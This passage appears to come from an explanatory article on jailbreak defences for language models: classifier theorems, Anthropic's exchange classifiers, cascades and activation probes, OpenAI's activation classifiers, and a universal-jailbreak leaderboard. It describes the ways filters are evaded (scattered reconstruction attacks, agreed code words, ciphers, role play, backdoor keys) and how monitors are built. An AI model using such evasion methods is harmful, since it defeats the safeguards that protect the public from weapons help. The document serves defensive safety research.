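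A provider could also send a random sample of messages to the slow filter. If it sent 5% of them, the average checking time would be 4.5 times as long, and an attacker who sent 20 hidden requests would have a 64% chance of facing at least one slow check. The slow filter could even run after the model had replied. That would be too late to stop the answer, but the provider might still suspend the account. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to filters that must finish much sooner than the model.

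Ball and colleagues also prove that someone who has planted a secret key in a model can write harmful prompts that even a filter with more computation than the model can't distinguish from innocent ones. This is mainly a concern for people who use models from sources they don't trust.

### Changing what the filter can see or do

A filter can also rewrite prompts instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Changing "make" to "prepare" in the bread question barely affects its meaning but could destroy a hidden digit. Ball and colleagues prove that a hidden request can survive some kinds of rewriting, using methods from *watermarking*, which marks a model's text so that its developer can recognise it later. The proof covers only edits that the watermark can survive, and no known watermark survives every kind of edit.

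Checking the answer helps more than checking the prompt. In the theorem on prompts, the model solves the puzzle and replies in readable text, so an output filter could recognise the bread recipe however the user had asked for it. In a separate theorem by Ball and colleagues, the model hides a puzzle in its answer. Since the maker of a puzzle has a shortcut, the model can create one that even a more powerful filter can't solve in time. A user could solve it by leaving a computer running for a week. Ball and colleagues point out that this user, unlike the one in Glukhov and colleagues' argument, doesn't need to agree on a secret with the model.

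That theorem again requires a specially built model, and it is meant for answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

All these theorems assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. To answer a hidden request, the model must first decrypt it, so the decrypted request must be present at some point in the model's computation. A check on the activations at that point wouldn't have to solve the puzzle again. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs access to the model's internals as well as computation comparable to the model's, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The last claim goes too far, because a probe that reuses the main model's work can require very little extra computation.

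Glukhov and colleagues left checks that use trained probes on a model's activations out of their analysis because a probe can make mistakes and so offers no guarantee. Access to activations can remove the computational barrier, but it doesn't fix the recognition failures that seem to occur in small models.

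## Classifiers that read the request and the answer together

Many of these theorems are about filters that judge a prompt or an answer alone. Anthropic's safeguards against help with weapons were similar at first, with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The company redesigned them after people found disguises that got past both.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The two classifiers surround a model that is also trained to refuse. They are meant only to stop *universal jailbreaks* for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works on most target questions in a domain. Someone without scientific training would need many detailed, correct answers to make such a weapon, so a trick that works once is much less dangerous than one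 that works on almost every question.

### Rules, invented examples and two classifiers

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of content to allow and content to block. A bakery's version might allow explanations of what yeast does and block the quantities in its secret recipe. Without the allowed content, a classifier could easily learn to block everything about bread.

A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases these examples, changes their standing instructions, and rewrites them using known jailbreak methods, sometimes several at once. A model also generates new attacks. The classifiers therefore train on many representations of the same content, and Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples.

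The input classifier also learns to block requests to set up a code with the model, and requests for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the request. It can do this without working out what the code hides.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still arriving. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises

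*L* = *λL*_text + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

where *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes cost the most. *L*_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which helps to keep the classifier from overfitting, and *λ* sets its weight.

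Sharma and colleagues got better results when they replaced *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far. Suppose the estimates for four tokens are 10%, 30%, 80% and 20%, and the threshold is 70%. The system stops at the third token and can't undo that, so the fourth estimate makes no difference.

### Red-teaming and the public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and counts 183 of them as active. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer.

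The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming tested the stricter prototype, so those results and these figures are for different systems.

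Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, as The Decoder reported. It had eight levels, and 339 people took part in more than 300,000 interactions. The classifiers held for five days, but four people eventually passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included ciphers and role play, so training on coded requests had evidently not covered every code.

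### Scattered requests and disguised answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that later tests found. One is the *reconstruction attack*, in which someone breaks a request into pieces and scatters them through longer, harmless material, such as a large program. The main model then has to find and join the pieces. An input classifier would have to do the same to recognise the request, and the individual pieces may not look alarming.

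The other weakness is output obfuscation. Suppose a user and a model agree to call flour "snow" and yeast "the sleeper". The model then writes, "Stir the sleeper into the snow and leave it somewhere warm." A classifier that receives only the answer could mistake this for a line from a fairy tale.

A more capable output classifier would not solve this problem if it still saw only the answer. The same sentence might be part of a real fairy tale in one conversation and a disguised recipe in another, and the classifier would have to give both the same label. A Base64 answer, however, can be decoded without the request, so better training or an ordinary decoder could help.

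The input classifier was supposed to catch the agreement about snow, but an attacker can scatter that agreement too. The two attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores combined both methods.

### Judging the whole exchange

An *exchange classifier* judges an answer together with the request that produced it. Anthropic's version first checks the request alone, then checks the answer alongside the request, in batches of tokens as the model writes. In the bread example, it receives both the agreement about snow and the sentence that uses it. Requests scattered in pieces also become easier to detect, because the model often starts its answer by reassembling the pieces.

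Glukhov and colleagues accept that their argument that any permitted answer could be a disguise doesn't cover a filter that reads the request and the answer together. But the classifier still has to understand the code, so a smaller classifier may fail on an alphabet that the main model can follow.

Anthropic didn't need special training for this change, because its input classifiers already worked well on whole exchanges. But a larger model now had to check the answers, which raised the cost of the safeguards by about 50%.

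Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight target questions past both designs. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate per query.

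That could be luck, because there were so few vulnerabilities. If the two designs were equally strong and each query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, although Anthropic doubts that this mattered much. The exchange classifier receives information that the output classifier never had, which is a better reason to expect an improvement.

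### Screening in two stages

To reduce computation, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one, an arrangement called a *cascade*. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes only those that look suspicious to the larger one. It can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its alarms lead to another check instead of a refusal.

If the classifiers cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

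*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Anthropic's small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, which is 57% less than sending everything to the large classifier. The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units, or 77%, so making it more efficient could save much more compute than making the large one more efficient.

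The cascade, combined with newer models and other improvements, used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier. Updating the large classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The rough calculation above gives 2.3, probably because Anthropic rounded its figures and the real system had other overhead.

One weakness of a cascade is that the large classifier never receives what the small one misses. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 86%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its own red-teaming examples. The small classifier may still miss a harmful exchange written in a cipher it can't decode.

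Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of these attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists, because the result depends on who takes part and what tools they use.

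### A probe as the first stage

Anthropic's next step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations. At token *t*, the probe calculates a score, called a *logit*:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*ψ*ₜ is a long list of activations from the model's layers. Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The function σ, which the Stanford language study also used, turns the score into a probability of harm.

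A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers average the scores over the last *M* tokens during training:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋*M*₊₁) / *M*

They found that 16 tokens worked well, but four are enough for an example with invented scores.

| Last four scores | Probability from the highest score alone | Average score | Probability after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, 5, −3 | 99% | −1 | 27% |
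| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 95% | 2.5 | 92% |

Averaging mostly removes the isolated spike but keeps the consistently high scores. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Training has another difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start with several harmless sentences. If the probe had to predict harm from the first word, it would learn to be suspicious of ordinary openings. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each token by

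*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ / *τ*)

The sum covers every token position *s* in the exchange that has an averaged score, and *τ* was 1. If an exchange had only two averaged scores, −2 for the opening and 3 for the harmful part, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%, so the probe could treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

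The probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already produced the activations. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Anthropic estimates that a probe using every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The theorem on fast filters doesn't cover such a probe.

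Anthropic tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in its training data. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all the layers. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the large one, though it raised more false alarms on harmless science questions. This is more encouraging than Kirch and colleagues' results with unfamiliar attacks, but these red-teamers may well have used methods similar to those in the training data.

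Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, because the probe tended to make different mistakes. The final system passes an exchange to a classifier when the probe's score is high enough, then calculates

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% probability of harm. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a high probe score.

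### What the redesign achieved

The table compares the four systems. It sets the cost of the separate input and output classifiers at 100.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by red-teamers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
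| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 1/40 of the compute of the exchange classifier and about 1/29 of that of the separate classifiers. The probe passes only 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic compares that rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. A fairer comparison is with the first row of the table, Anthropic's later version of the old design, which refused 0.073%. The final system also flagged more traffic than either of the two before it, so its main advantage is that it costs less to run. The rate doesn't show how many of the flagged queries were harmless or whether the system flagged people who write in Swahili more often.

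The evidence on robustness is stronger for the three newer designs together, all of which judge whole exchanges. They had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, and queries were independent, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. But Anthropic also changed the bounties and half the questions, so the designs weren't the only difference. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the programme had also failed to break the cascade, and outside experts had then broken it.

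### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI now uses a similar approach. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company added *activation classifiers*, which monitor a model's internal activations, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in July. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also has them. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines it, then either continues or ends the answer. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

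Another part of OpenAI's system first checks whether a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity. If so, a model trained to reason about safety decides whether the answer belongs to a forbidden category. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising an attempt to get harmful content, which is what Anthropic's first stage does. A text classifier could still miss the subject in an unfamiliar cipher, which may be one reason to use activations at this stage as well.

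GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but they also interrupted legitimate users more often. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that the institute reported.

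For Astra, OpenAI itself found more jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and it added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. The firms had more information than an ordinary attacker because they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

SecureBio, a research organisation that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards on both harmful and harmless requests.

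| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 65 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 78 points |

Astra refuses nearly five times as many harmless requests, but its gap is larger, so general caution doesn't fully explain its higher refusal rate. The results don't separate plain requests from disguised ones.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

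Developers also need a way to decide which reported attacks to fix first. The draft severity scale Anthropic published after the Fable 5 episode covers only cybersecurity. It adds up an attack's scores for gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery to give a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

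This scale scores a disguise only by its effects. A Base64 trick that anyone could look up would get the highest score for ease of discovery, while an unpublished alphabet that took a specialist months to develop would get zero. If the disguise made many of the model's answers wrong, so that an expert had to pick out the good ones, the score for what the attacker gains would fall. Two attacks with the same success rate could therefore get different levels.

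Reviewers can also raise the level when a jailbreak depends on a fundamental ability that will take a long time to protect. Reading codes that users explain in the prompt could be such an ability. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with other companies on a common rating system, so Anthropic's draft may change or be replaced.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Companies mostly test their own systems with their own attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), led by the safety organisation FAR.AI, used the same attacks on models from four companies. The attacks were 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak methods and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas. The newest models had these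 results in July 2026.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The difference between the models is very large, and changing the assumptions behind the estimates didn't change the models' order.

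Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without any attack and recorded how often the company's service blocked them before the model wrote anything. For Claude Fable 5, the service blocked every request. The table shows the results for the more technical half of the requests on the two weaker systems, alongside the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

| Area | Gemini, plain requests blocked | Gemini, cost | Grok, plain requests blocked | Grok, cost |
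|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 3% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 97% | Over $14,200 | 81% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 3% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cybersecurity | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology is the only area where both services blocked most of the plain requests, and the only one where random search found no universal jailbreak. This suggests that filters outside the model helped prevent universal jailbreaks. But they may not be necessary in every area, since GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked no more than 20% of the plain requests about chemical, nuclear or explosive weapons, and none of the attacks on it was universal in those areas either.

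The biology result could also be partly due to the automatic judge, which missed 33% of the successful biology attacks when compared with human reviewers. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. They can't be spread quite that evenly, because the same method found universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than a zero in cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11%.

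### How much of the leaderboard tests encodings

The attacks draw on 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 are ways to frame the request, such as a document with a gap to fill, and 21 are additions, such as a persona for the model. Another 6 are follow-up messages. The remaining 17 transform the content. They include methods that turn text into images as well as encodings such as Base64, ROT13 and lookalike letters, so encodings make up less than a quarter of the building blocks.

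Each attack used at most one transformation, because chaining them tended to produce prompts the models couldn't understand. The leaderboard therefore leaves out layered ciphers, which worked better than single ones on GPT-4o. It also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The public version withholds the details of successful methods, so readers can't tell how many of the universal jailbreaks on Gemini and Grok used an encoding.

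Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can read common encodings and data formats, but warn against relying on filters alone. They also suggest monitoring the model's hidden reasoning. A user can ask for an answer in cipher, but the developer doesn't have to train the model to follow such instructions in its reasoning, so the reasoning may stay readable. That advantage could shrink if later models, like GPT-6 Astra, gain more control over what they write in their reasoning.

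The zero success rates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't rule out successful attacks of the kinds tested. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain among them.
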